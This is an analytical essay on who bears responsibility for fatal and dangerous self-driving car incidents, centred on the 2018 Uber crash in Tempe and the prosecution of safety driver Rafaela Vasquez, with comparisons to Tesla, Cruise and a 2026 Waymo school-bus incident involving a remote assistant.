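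Green thinks that many or most ordinary drivers would have hit Herzberg, and concludes that Vasquez's looking away had no effect on the outcome. Green may be right about ordinary drivers if Herzberg was as hard to see as the video suggests, but the conclusion about Vasquez is too strong. A driver who noticed Herzberg only two seconds before impact and reacted in 1.5 seconds could still have slowed from 39 mph to 30.

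Green is more persuasive when he says somebody supervising a reliable machine will react more slowly than somebody driving. Liang, Calvert and van Lint report that people in the laboratory took an average of 2.72 seconds to regain control. A driver who noticed Herzberg on leaving the curve and took that long would have had just enough time to avoid her. Anyone slower would have hit her, and Vasquez got no timely alert. The NTSB says an attentive operator would "likely" have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, and the timing supports the word "likely".

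### What the brakes could have done at 1.2 seconds

When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg and travelling at 43.2 mph. If it had braked at 0.92 g at that instant, it would have stopped in just under 21 metres, about a metre and a half short of her. This assumes the brakes act instantly. A delay of a tenth of a second would have used up the whole margin, and with a delay of 0.3 seconds the car would have hit her at about 17 mph.

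Uber limited its software's braking to a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, or 0.71 g. Braking at that limit from 1.2 seconds before the crash would have reduced the impact speed to about 18 mph. This follows from v² = u² − 2ad, where v is the impact speed, u is the speed when braking starts, a is the deceleration and d is the distance to Herzberg.

The car's deceleration also could not build up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. At that rate, the car needed 1.4 seconds to go from no braking to the maximum, longer than the time it had left. With both limits in force, it would still have hit Herzberg at between 30 and 35 mph.

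If Uber had removed only the rule against braking merely to soften a crash, the impact speed would hardly have changed, because the one-second delay would have left just 0.2 seconds for braking. Removing only the delay would have made the alarm sound a second earlier, but the software would still have calculated that it could not avoid the crash within its limits, and would have slowed the car gently. The car could have braked effectively only if Uber had changed several of these settings together. After the crash, Uber did this by removing the delay, allowing braking to soften a collision and raising to 20 metres per second cubed the limit on how quickly braking could build up. It reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph.

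### What each party could have prevented

One way to compare the parties is to ask whether the crash would still have happened if only one of them had acted differently. If Vasquez had been watching the road, she would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

Several of Uber's decisions contributed to the crash, and the most direct concerned its software. Uber later replayed the sensor data through a September 2018 version, which kept an object's previous positions when its class changed and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In the simulation, this version recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than four seconds before it, which would have prevented the crash. The result should be treated with some caution because Uber ran the simulation itself, on a crash it already knew about. But the need for such software was easy to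 foresee. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, its operators regularly met people crossing away from crosswalks, and it trained those operators with dummies that did the same.

Uber also had Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, the warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact and the brakes would have engaged 1.4 seconds before. In 17 of 20 variations on how Herzberg walked, the car slowed enough for her to get clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. However, the simulations assumed perfect sensors, and the real car was travelling slightly above 43 mph, the highest speed at which the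 pedestrian function could avoid or soften a collision.

An independent British test centre, Thatcham Research, also drove the same model of Volvo at a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided it or slowed considerably. After the crash, Uber changed the frequency of its own radars and worked with Volvo on a rule for the brakes, which shows that Uber could solve the incompatibility.

About five months before the crash, Uber stopped putting a second operator in each car. The second operator sat in the passenger seat and recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber said that a new tablet made this task simple enough for the driver, and that the change let it run more test cars. Vasquez probably would not have watched a programme for 39 minutes next to a colleague. But a second operator might not have seen Herzberg, since part of that job was looking at a screen.

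Uber filmed each operator, but supervisors rarely checked the video unless somebody had reported a violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, these checks caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. Uber dismissed nine and retrained nine, although the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman’s Factual Report* describes a policy of dismissing anyone who physically used a phone while operating a test car. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings, so nobody knows whether a review would have caught her earlier. She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode and had received a performance award.

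Uber's main defence against automation complacency was a rule that operators keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. The company had no operational safety division and no formal safety plan. Streetsblog's *Uber's Software Flaws Led to Fatal Crash* (2019) reports that Uber later acknowledged it had underestimated how difficult the operators' task was. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car and installed a camera that chimes when the driver looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor. If such a chime had sounded three seconds into Vasquez's last glance, she would have looked up about three seconds before impact, and could have stopped if she had then noticed Herzberg and reacted within 1.9 seconds. The system would also have reported her 26.5-second glance more than 20 minutes before the crash.

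Arizona's role in the crash is harder to test. The state required no application or safety plan from companies that tested with a person in the car, and Uber submitted neither. A reviewer might have asked how Uber kept its drivers attentive and refused permission without a good answer, but Uber would also have had to keep its promises afterwards. The NTSB notes that no comprehensive study has measured whether the stricter state rules work. Arizona suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, but by November 2019 it had not changed its requirements for other companies.

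Herzberg would have lived if she had waited for the car to pass. Arizona law required her to give way, signs on the median directed pedestrians to the crosswalk, and the car's headlights were in view. Her blood contained a level of methamphetamine that strongly indicates impairment, which the NTSB says may have affected her perception or judgment. But the nearest crosswalk was 380 feet (116 metres) away, and the median had a brick design that looked like a footpath leading to the road. The city later replaced the bricks with rocks. Arizona law also requires drivers to take care to avoid pedestrians, including those who cross in the wrong place.

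Vasquez, Uber and Herzberg could each probably have prevented the death alone. That makes all three causes in Porter and colleagues' sense, but it doesn't show how much blame each deserves. A different choice by Herzberg would have been the most certain to prevent the death, yet few people would conclude that she was the most to blame. The parties differ more clearly in how much time they had and what they knew. Herzberg and Vasquez had seconds to correct their mistakes, though Vasquez had made hers before the trip began, when she set up the phone. Uber had months to correct its own, along with a record of previous phone violations and engineers who knew what the software could not do.

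### The board's probable cause

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system because her personal phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, all resulting from an inadequate safety culture. It listed Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight as further factors.

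The rest of the report has a different emphasis, and someone who read only its findings and recommendations would probably think it was mainly about Uber. Of the 19 findings, 11 concern Uber's technology, management or later improvements, and two concern Vasquez's inattention. The six recommendations go to the federal road safety regulator, Arizona, an association of state motor vehicle officials and Uber.

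Green agrees with almost all of the NTSB's analysis but calls its conclusion astonishing. He suspects that investigators name the human action closest in time to the crash as the probable cause and treat earlier decisions as contributing factors. He adds that they did so inconsistently here, since Herzberg's crossing and the software's failure were just as close in time. The software's failure appears in the probable cause statement only indirectly, through Uber's risk assessment.

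The NTSB's choice can reasonably be defended, though its own report seems to weaken that defence considerably. The NTSB regarded the software as experimental and therefore expected it to fail. Uber had put a driver in the car to deal with such failures, so the unexpected event was that the driver wasn't watching. But the NTSB also described long visual distraction as "a typical effect of automation complacency" and said that people are very poor at monitoring automation. If so, the driver's failure was to be expected too. The vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, came close to this view in a separate statement, in which he called the crash "predictable and avoidable" and accused Uber's managers, as well as Vasquez, of complacency.

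Complacency only partly excuses the driver. It can explain why a driver's attention drifts, and perhaps why using a phone seemed harmless after 73 uneventful trips. It is a weaker excuse for starting a television programme minutes before taking the car onto a public road, against a rule she had been taught. She had enough control over the car to be blamed, and she knew her job, but she had no warning that the software was about to fail. The evidence supports naming her distraction as a cause, but it would equally support naming Uber's reliance on a single, unsupervised driver as the probable cause and her distraction as a contributing factor. The board could have made that change without altering any of its 19 findings.

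Neither version would be a finding of legal fault. The NTSB states that it "does not assign fault or blame", and federal law bars litigants from using its accident reports as evidence in civil suits for damages. The day after the board adopted the report, its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, told a Senate committee that the board's purpose is to prevent further accidents (*Highly Automated Vehicles*, 2019). The Tempe police, who had a different purpose, had concluded 17 months earlier that the crash would not have occurred if Vasquez had been watching the road, and prosecutors later charged her.

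## Why the safety driver was prosecuted and Uber was not

The day after the crash, Tempe police chief Sylvia Moir said that Uber was probably not at fault. She had watched video from the car, and she told the *San Francisco Chronicle* that it "would have been difficult to avoid this collision" whether a person or a computer was driving. Jenkins (2018), in *Police Say Uber Is Likely Not at Fault for Its Self-Driving Car*, noted that this potentially moved the blame to Elaine Herzberg. A day later Moir called the crash "unavoidable" in a second newspaper interview, according to Phoenix New Times' *Tempe Police Chief Regrets Premature Blabbing About Self-Driving Uber Crash*.

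Moir did not rule out charges against Rafaela Vasquez, and her officers were already considering them. In the early hours of 19 March, an officer told Vasquez that a criminal case was a "hypothetical possibility" but he didn't foresee one. By the end of that day the police had a search warrant for any phone in the car, which named vehicular manslaughter as the crime under investigation (Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022) describes both). In late May the streaming service Hulu reported that her personal phone had been playing a television programme. On 21 June the police published their finding that the crash was "entirely avoidable", and they asked prosecutors to charge Vasquez with manslaughter.

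### From the police report to the plea

The Maricopa County Attorney would normally have made the decision, but that office had worked with Uber on a public safety campaign. Because of this conflict of interest, it sent the file to the Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Polk. Polk (2019) replied on 4 March 2019 that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". She gave no reasons, as the law firm Jones Day (2019) pointed out. She also thought the video of the collision probably did not show events accurately, and recommended that an expert work out what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen.

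With Uber cleared, Polk reasoned that Maricopa County no longer had a conflict of interest, so she returned the case without deciding whether to charge Vasquez. Her reasoning may be formally correct, but the result is uncomfortable. An office whose conflict had kept it from judging Uber then had to decide whether to charge an Uber employee, whose defence was bound to consist largely of blaming the company.

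A Maricopa County grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide on 27 August 2020, and she pleaded not guilty on 15 September (FOX 10 Phoenix's *Operator of self-driving Uber that struck, killed Tempe woman pleads not guilty*). She faced four to eight years in prison. The county attorney, Allister Adel, treated the case as one of distracted driving, which she called "an issue of great importance in our community" (Phoenix New Times' *Uber Backup Driver Indicted in 2018 Self-Driving Crash That Killed Woman*). The National Transportation Safety Board's report, which described Uber's failings at length, had been public for nine months when Vasquez was indicted, but prosecutors charged nobody else.

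Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment on 28 July 2023, more than five years after the crash, so the case never went to trial. Judge David Garbarino sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer had asked for six months of unsupervised probation, according to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*.

The offence was an "undesignated felony", which the court can later designate as a felony or a misdemeanor. Until it does, the offence is treated as a misdemeanor for most purposes but as a felony for a few, such as DNA collection, according to a Maricopa County Superior Court order in another defendant's case. MLex's *Driver in Uber autonomous vehicle pleads guilty in Arizona crash* (2023) reports that the judge would make it a misdemeanor only if Vasquez completed her sentence. Her three years ended in July 2026, but there seems to be no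 public report of the court's decision.

### What the state had to prove against her

Under the Arizona Legislature's *13-1102. Negligent homicide; classification*, a person commits negligent homicide by causing someone's death with criminal negligence. *Negligent Homicide in Arizona (A.R.S. §13-1102)*, by the Phoenix law firm DM Cantor, defines criminal negligence as failing to perceive a substantial and unjustifiable risk, when that failure is a "gross deviation" from the care a reasonable person would take in the situation. The state need not show that the defendant knew about the danger, but it must show more than the ordinary carelessness that would be enough for a civil claim.

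The state must also prove causation: that the death would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct. Other people's mistakes do not disprove it. In *State v. Shumway* (1983), summarised in vLex's *§ 6.4 HOMICIDE*, the Arizona Supreme Court held that a victim's negligence is no defence to negligent homicide, although a jury may consider it when deciding whether the defendant was criminally negligent. So Herzberg's decision to cross where she did could not clear Vasquez by itself, but it could help Vasquez's lawyers argue that her conduct fell short of a gross deviation. Uber's mistakes would probably have helped Vasquez in the same limited way.

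Being at work was not a defence for the safety driver either. Under Justia's *§ 13-306* (2023), a person who commits an offence on behalf of an enterprise is as liable as if they had acted for themselves. Prosecutors could have charged individual managers at Uber under the same rule.

Vasquez admitted to endangerment, which means recklessly exposing another person to a substantial risk of imminent death or physical injury. In Arizona, a person is reckless if they are aware of a serious risk and consciously disregard it, which is more blameworthy than failing to notice the risk. However, the state doesn't have to prove that the risk led to a death. Vasquez therefore admitted to a worse state of mind than the original charge required, in exchange for a conviction for a lesser crime.

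This bargain removed one of the prosecutors' hardest problems. A homicide conviction would have required proof beyond reasonable doubt that Herzberg would have lived if Vasquez had been watching the road. The timing leaves room for doubt, and the defence would surely have called experts to say so. The prosecutors never explained the plea in these terms. Rachel Mitchell, the county attorney by then, said only that it had taken "a multitude of factors" into account, as 12News' *Backup driver of self-driving Uber car takes plea deal for fatal crash* reports.

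### What it takes to convict a company

A company has no mind that could fail to perceive a risk, so the law has to specify whose conduct and whose thoughts count as the company's. The Arizona Legislature's *13-305. Criminal liability of enterprises; definitions* provides three routes, which a summary by the Arizona House of Representatives sets out in full:

1. The company failed to carry out a specific duty that the law imposed on it.
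2. Its directors, or a "high managerial agent" acting within their job, committed, authorised, ordered or "recklessly tolerated" the offence.
3. An ordinary employee committed the offence while working on the company's behalf, and the offence is either a misdemeanor or one whose statute makes enterprises liable.

Negligent homicide is a felony, so Vasquez's negligence would not normally have been enough to convict Uber. Prosecutors would have needed to show that Uber breached a specific legal duty or that a senior manager was criminally negligent.

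An Arizona jury has convicted a company in this way. After two men died in an underground sewage tank belonging to a utility called Far West Water & Sewer, the jury found the company guilty of negligent homicide, aggravated assault, endangerment and breaking safety standards. The company's president and sewage supervisor both had long experience with federal workplace safety rules, according to the trial evidence described on Quimbee, a website of legal case summaries. The company argued on appeal that neither man was senior enough for his actions to count as its own. In 2010 the Arizona Court of Appeals disagreed and upheld the convictions, because both men had real discretion over operations and safety (PastPaperHero's *State v. Far W. Water & Sewer, Inc*).

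*Far West* shows that Uber was not immune from prosecution. If a sewage supervisor can be a high managerial agent, the person who ran test operations at Uber's self-driving division could probably have been one too. But the prosecutors in *Far West* could also point to detailed federal rules. Arizona had hardly any rules for testing self-driving cars, so Uber had few specific duties to breach and was harder to prosecute.

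The difference between the two possible cases becomes clearer when we set the evidence beside the legal requirements.

| What prosecutors must prove | Evidence against Vasquez | Evidence against Uber |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct it was | Her own, recorded on video | Several managers and engineers, over many months |
| A gross failure to perceive a serious risk | She looked down repeatedly, although she had trained to watch the road | Warnings about inattention, which reached different people at different times |
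| The death would not have happened otherwise | An attentive driver would probably have stopped or slowed | Better software or a second operator might have prevented it |

Uber also had an innocent explanation for each decision. It could say that it removed the second operator because of the new tablet and switched off Volvo's emergency braking because of the radar clash. A jury would have had to find that at least one of these decisions was a gross deviation from reasonable care by one senior person. It could not add up the minor failings of ten people. In Vasquez's case, prosecutors had time-stamped evidence that one person had broken one rule.

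### The evidence about the phones

The case against Vasquez looked strong mainly because the television talent show *The Voice* was streaming on a phone in the car. The in-car video showed her taking a phone from her purse at about the time the stream began and putting it near her right knee, where she kept looking. Police and federal investigators both concluded that this was the phone streaming the programme.

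Her lawyers, Marci Kratter and Albert Morrison, disputed this in July 2021 in *Defendant's Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause*, which asked the court to send the case back to the grand jury. They wrote that Vasquez had two phones in the car, a work phone in a black case and a personal phone in a shiny gold one. The phone by her knee had a black case. When the police examined the phones, they found Hulu only on the gold one, and the only media application on the black one was YouTube. The video shows her picking up the gold phone after the crash from what seems to be the front passenger seat. On this account, she was listening to the programme, which Uber allowed, and looking at work messages on Slack, which Uber required its operators to monitor.

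The argument about the cases is good if the video shows what the lawyers say it does. It relies on physical details that an independent expert could have checked, and the police report itself mentions a black case. The prosecutors appear not to have published a response.

The part about Slack is less convincing. Wired reports that Vasquez told federal investigators in April 2018 that her personal phone was in her purse behind her, her work phone was on the passenger seat and she had been looking at Uber's tablet. The 2021 account changes where both phones were and what she was looking at. Kratter and Morrison cite no message that she was reading in the last seconds, and explain that the police's software could not detect Slack activity. They also contradict themselves about Slack, writing in a footnote that it was installed on both phones and later that it was only on the work phone. They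 acknowledge that Uber told operators not to touch their phones in the car, and to look away from the road for no more than five seconds at a time. Vasquez had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the previous lap.

It is quite possible that the safety driver was listening to the talent show and not watching it, but less likely that she was simply reading messages as Uber had told her to. The difference matters because watching a show at 44 mph looks like a gross deviation from reasonable care to almost anybody. Reading messages that an employer insists on is a much more ordinary failure, and some jurors would have blamed the employer for it.

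Whether Vasquez was watching television or reading Slack also matters for Uber's liability. If she was watching television, she was breaking the company's rules for her own entertainment, and Uber could say it had no part in the offence. If she was reading Slack because managers demanded it, they had arguably authorised the distraction that killed Herzberg, which comes much closer to the second route in Arizona's statute. Polk cleared Uber more than two years before the lawyers filed their motion. If Polk assumed, as the police report did, that Vasquez was watching a programme, the case against Uber would have looked weaker to her than it might have been.

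### What the grand jury heard

A grand jury hears evidence from the prosecutor, usually without the defence present, and decides whether there is probable cause for a trial, not whether the accused is guilty. In Arizona the prosecutor must present any "clearly exculpatory" evidence, meaning evidence strong enough to deter the jurors from finding probable cause. Kratter and Morrison argued that the prosecutor had failed to do this and that the detective who testified had misled the jurors. They wrote as advocates, but they quote the transcript, and at least one of their complaints can be checked with arithmetic.

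The detective testified that an average person would have stopped in time. He said that studies give a range of driver reaction times and that he always used the "upper most value", which favours the driver. According to the lawyers, the range in his report ran from 0.6 to 1.25 seconds, but the calculation behind his testimony used 0.5 seconds. The police's published claim that an attentive driver would have stopped with 42.6 feet to spare matches a reaction time of 0.5 seconds. At 43.5 mph the car covers 32 feet in that time, and the police put its braking distance at 68.5 feet, which leaves 42.6 of the 143 feet in their calculation. With a reaction time of 1.25 seconds, the car covers 80 feet before it starts to brake and hits Herzberg at 12 mph. The lawyers say that the detective had also done this calculation and did not mention it.

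The complaint is serious, although a collision at 12 mph would have been far less likely to kill her. The jurors might still have indicted Vasquez if they had heard both figures.

The lawyers' other main complaint was about the standard of care. Criminal negligence depends on what a reasonable person would do "in the situation", and the lawyers argued that the jurors should have compared Vasquez with other people who monitor automated cars, not with ordinary drivers. They wrote that the words "automation complacency" never appear in the transcript and that nobody told the jurors Uber had removed the second operator. Visual Expert, Marc Green's website, similarly argues that the police report ignored how much worse people perform when they supervise a self-driving car.

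The comparison with other operators was surely the right one, but it helps Vasquez less than her lawyers hoped. They argued that if inattention is a typical effect of automation, it cannot "by definition" be a gross deviation from reasonable care. But typical behavior can still be unreasonable. Most drivers sometimes speed, and some do so in grossly dangerous ways. A better argument would be that even a careful operator doing their best would have lost attention in the same way. That is plausible for an operator whose mind wandered, but less so for one who looked at a phone for half a minute.

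Other operators' views may be the best evidence of what was reasonable in that job, and they seem to have judged the safety driver harshly. Uber fired one operator, Flavio Beltran, for taking a photograph with his phone in early 2018, and he believed he would not have done it with a colleague in the car. Wired asked him whether his lapse was so different from hers. "No, no, no, no, no," he replied, and said that hers was like "going above and beyond not doing your job". Beltran had reasons to distance himself from her, since the crash had ended the programme he was proud of, but he also knew from experience how tempting the phone was.

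The lawyers wrote that Uber had incorrectly told operators that Volvo's emergency braking was always on. If so, Vasquez believed that a tested safety system would catch a mistake by her or the car. That would make her inattention easier to understand, though her training had taught her to watch the road anyway. Phoenix New Times' *Was the Backup Driver in an Uber Autonomous Car Crash Wrongfully Charged?* found the lawyers' explanation incomplete.

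A judge denied the motion. The lawyers raised the issues again in a June 2022 letter to the county attorney, after her office had announced that it would dismiss a different prosecutor for misleading grand juries, among other things. The office replied that the judge had already ruled on these issues (ABC15's *Defense claims woman falsely charged for Uber crash*). Because of the plea a year later, no trial jury compared the two phones.

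### The case nobody brought

In a case against Uber, the most useful evidence would have been that senior people knew operators were not paying attention and chose to carry on. There was some evidence of this. Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, emailed executives and lawyers that some of the car operators seemed poorly trained. He urged the company to put a second operator back in each car and said that running far fewer cars would make an accident much less likely. Wired also quotes Jonathan Barentine, who trained the operators, as saying that his colleagues were "very uneasy" about the change to one operator per car.

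A second insider, a technical program manager, phoned the Tempe detective in charge of the case. In a recorded 48-minute call, the manager said that Uber had ignored his warnings about inattention for years. According to Kratter and Morrison, who heard the recording, he also said that other operators had fallen asleep at the wheel, and that Uber had built an alert for drivers who took their hands off the steering wheel and then removed it. He worried that Vasquez would take too much of the blame, though he thought she might bear some of it.

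Google had met the same problem in 2013, when it let employees commute in self-driving cars on condition that they watched the road. Some typed on their phones or slept while the car drove on the highway, and Google stopped the experiment within weeks. A prosecutor could have used this to show that a reasonable company would have seen the risk.

This might not have been enough. Miller's email arrived too late for anyone to have ignored it for long. The caller's claims came from one man, and the lawyers who reported them were trying to shift blame to Uber. The company also had a phone policy and had fired people for breaking it, so its managers could say they had perceived the risk and acted on it. A jury might well have found them negligent in the ordinary sense and still acquitted them.

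But "no basis" is a stronger claim than "not enough evidence", and Polk never defended it. It is also unclear how much of this she saw. Kratter and Morrison say that the detective wrote no report of the call and never asked for the documents the caller offered. The National Transportation Safety Board published its findings about Uber's safety culture eight months after Polk's letter. She reviewed what the police gave her, and they had relied heavily on Uber because the car's software was proprietary and only the company could interpret its data. Three days after the crash, at a meeting Vasquez did not attend, Uber's representatives told investigators that the system had recognised Herzberg and done nothing to avoid her because that was Vasquez's job.

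### Was Vasquez a moral crumple zone?

Elish's description fits the treatment of Uber better than it fits the treatment of Vasquez. Prosecutors charged the last person who could have acted and nobody who had designed her job. Uber supplied the technical account of the crash, which put the responsibility on her. The prosecutor, Tiffany Brady, told the judge at sentencing that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. Brady's statement leaves out the tablet that operators had to use after Uber removed the second person, as well as any messages. Elish's theory predicts this kind of simplification, in which a complicated system's failure is described as one person's failure to do a simple thing.

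The press coverage only partly fits Elish's account. She expected the operator to be blamed soon after an accident, before anyone had investigated. In Tempe, the police chief first pointed to the victim, while experts criticised Arizona's lax rules. Reporters began blaming Vasquez three months later, when the police released the Hulu records. Some of what they wrote was cruel. The *Daily Mail* put her old felony conviction in its headline, and strangers insulted her for being transgender. But the coverage changed mainly because of new evidence about what she had done, which reporters could hardly have ignored.

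Vasquez's control over the car is harder to reconcile with the theory. She had a brake pedal, a clear rule and several seconds in which looking up would probably have helped, and automation complacency only partly excuses her. Her own lawyer told the judge that there was "responsibility involving everybody here", including his client. Some criminal charge was defensible. She did something dangerous in a job that encouraged it, so probation for endangerment seems about right, and a long prison sentence would have been too harsh.

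Blaming Vasquez did not protect Uber's public image or business for long. Arizona suspended the company's testing, and Uber laid off its Tempe operators within about two months and sold the whole self-driving division in December 2020. Whether blaming her protected Uber from prosecution is less clear. Polk cleared the company 17 months before anybody charged Vasquez, so the indictment cannot have caused that decision, but the police's focus on her phone may have contributed to it. Within about a month of Polk's letter, investors had put $1 billion into the division, which suggests that the end of the criminal threat had financial value. The state of Arizona took a different view of Uber's responsibility when its own money was at stake. In fighting a civil suit by Herzberg's daughter, it argued that Uber was vicariously liable for its employee.

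Vasquez was partly to blame, but she was also a moral crumple zone because she took Uber's share of the blame as well as her own. Prosecutors had good reason to charge her, but they never publicly explained why they charged only her.

### A Tesla owner and a company with no driver

A California case helps show how much the decision to prosecute depended on there being a person in the seat. In December 2019, Kevin Aziz Riad's Tesla left a freeway in Gardena with Autopilot on, ran a red light at 74 mph and hit a Honda, killing two people. Prosecutors charged him with manslaughter but did not charge Tesla. LAist describes the case as probably the first felony prosecution of a driver using a partially automated system. He pleaded no contest, and a judge gave him two years of probation in June 2023, a month before Vasquez's plea.

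Aziz Riad had less of an excuse than Vasquez in one respect. He owned the car and chose to use Autopilot, whereas Vasquez was paid to sit through the same loop 73 times. Autopilot is also only a driver assistance system, so he was legally the driver throughout. But he had no employer to train him or remind him that the system would fail, and Tesla's marketing had given many owners an exaggerated idea of what it could do. The two defendants received similar sentences although their duties were quite different. In both cases, prosecutors charged the person who should have braked and no one else over the deaths.

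When a car has no safety driver, there is no one in the seat to blame. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car struck her and stopped. Because its software had misclassified the collision, it then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with serious injuries. Cruise left the dragging out of its report to the federal road safety regulator.

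In November 2024 Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. It agreed to pay a criminal fine of $500,000 under a deferred prosecution agreement, in which the government drops the charge if the company keeps to certain terms. Federal prosecutors thus held the company criminally responsible for what its employees wrote afterwards, not for what its car had done to the woman underneath it. Federal law made this fairly easy. It generally treats an employee's crime as the company's if the employee committed it in the course of their work and at least partly for the company's benefit, even if no senior manager was involved. For a prosecutor, a false report is also much like a glance at a phone, because each is a single act by an identifiable person on a known date.

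Nobody faced a criminal charge for the design that let the car move with a person beneath it. Perhaps nobody deserved one, since a design error can be an honest mistake. But the outcome suggests that removing the safety driver does not shift criminal responsibility for a crash to the company, and may leave nobody to prosecute.

As of late 2026, no remote operator is known to have been prosecuted for harm done by an autonomous vehicle. This may mean little, because remote assistants have existed for only a few years and have seldom been involved in serious injuries. If a case arose in Arizona, the log of the assistant's answer would give prosecutors the same kind of precise record that the video gave them in Tempe. But they would find it much harder to show a gross deviation from reasonable care, at least if the assistant had looked at the picture, considered the question for a few seconds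 and got it wrong. An assistant who approved requests without looking at them would be closer to Vasquez's position.

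## How a remote operator's answer becomes the reported cause

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing, and two stop arms, the hinged signs that tell drivers to wait, were extended from its side. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Its software sent a question to a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

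Nobody was hurt. According to the NTSB, five human drivers also passed the bus, though they could all see it directly. The incident matters mainly because the board published both the question and the answer, which makes it probably the clearest public example of a remote assistant's mistake.

### Who decided what

The answer was one step in a longer sequence, and the assistant controlled only that step.

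| Step | What happened in Austin | Who controlled it |
|---|---|---|
| The car stops | It stopped before any other vehicle did | Waymo's software |
| The software asks for help | It sent one question about the bus | Waymo's engineers, who decided when a car asks and in what form |
| The assistant gets a view of the scene | The board has not said what the view contained | Waymo, which designed the cameras and the screen |
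| The assistant answers | "No" | The assistant |
| The car acts on the answer | It drove past the bus | The software, under rules the engineers wrote |
| The answer enters the record | The public knows the wording, the reply and the assistant's location | Waymo, which keeps the log, and the board, which chose what to release |

The question combines two conditions, that the vehicle is a school bus and that its signals are on. "No" is the right answer if either is false. The log would therefore show the same "no" whether the assistant mistook the bus for a delivery truck or overlooked its flashing lights. The assistant also answered only a factual question, not whether the car should go, and so never explicitly approved passing the bus.

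What the assistant saw matters even more. They may have seen a still picture taken between two flashes, when the lights were dark. Three cars had already passed in the lane between the bus and the Waymo car, and one could have briefly blocked the camera. A fourth passed just before the assistant replied, which may have suggested that the bus's signals were off. But if the assistant had a clear view of the extended stop arms and didn't look properly, the mistake was careless and they deserve some blame.

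Engineers had also decided what the car would do after a "No". They could have required a second assistant to agree, or had the car keep checking for the stop arms as it approached. Perhaps it did check and missed them. The board lists the events in order but does not say whether the car would have stayed where it was if the assistant had answered "Yes". It probably would have, since otherwise there would be little reason to ask. But Waymo's cars had already driven past many stopped school buses for reasons unrelated to an assistant.

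### The earlier passes and the recall

By late 2025 the Austin school district had counted 19 times that school year when a Waymo car illegally passed one of its buses. In a letter to Waymo quoted by The Robot Report, the district described a car passing a bus "only moments after a student crossed in front of the vehicle", while the student was still in the road.

In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the formal notice of a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, Waymo traced the problem to its software. Waymo designs its cars to get out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. As a result, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to get out of its way.

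Waymo noticed the first case on 22 September, and its engineers found the mechanism in October. They sent a correction to the fleet between 5 and 17 November, so that staying still for a school bus took priority over getting out of the way. By then Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. Waymo does not mention remote assistance in the recall report.

In January, as in the earlier incidents, a car stopped for a school bus and then drove on too soon, but this time a remote assistant had answered a question before the car moved off. The car should already have had the software correction, which Waymo says also contained "other enhancements" to behaviour around school buses, though it does not describe them. If one of them was to send questions about the bus's signals to a remote assistant, then Waymo fixed a software fault partly by handing the judgement to a person, but no public document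 confirms this.

Waymo's managers had other ways to prevent the January incident, and far more time to consider them than the assistant had. *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (Shepardson, Reuters, 2026) reports that the school district had asked Waymo to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could ensure that its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused. *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* (Koopman) adds that the company could have put safety drivers in the cars or used bus-tracking apps to avoid buses.

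Waymo says in its defence that its cars do better than people. The district has recorded thousands of violations in the same school year, most of them by human drivers. But Austin has vastly more human drivers than Waymo cars, so the totals are weak evidence of who is safer. Koopman roughly calculates that Waymo's rate of school bus violations is perhaps ten times that of human drivers. Even if he is wrong by a large factor, the refusal looks hard to justify.

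The correction may not have worked. In November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, opened an inquiry into whether the recall had fixed the fault in 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo said the correction was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that Waymo says it has had no citations since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a citation requires a camera or a witness.

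A January mistake by one assistant in Michigan is a poor explanation for why Waymo cars pass school buses. It is not public how many of the later incidents involved an assistant's answer. If few did, the mistake explains very little of the pattern. If many did, several assistants got much the same question wrong, and the fault is more likely in the question or the picture.

### "Human error" in the headlines

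The NTSB released its preliminary page on 3 March 2026, warning that the information could change and saying that it was still working to determine the cause. Two days later, the trade magazine School Bus Fleet published *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). The headline contradicts the article itself, which correctly explains further down that the board will determine the probable cause later.

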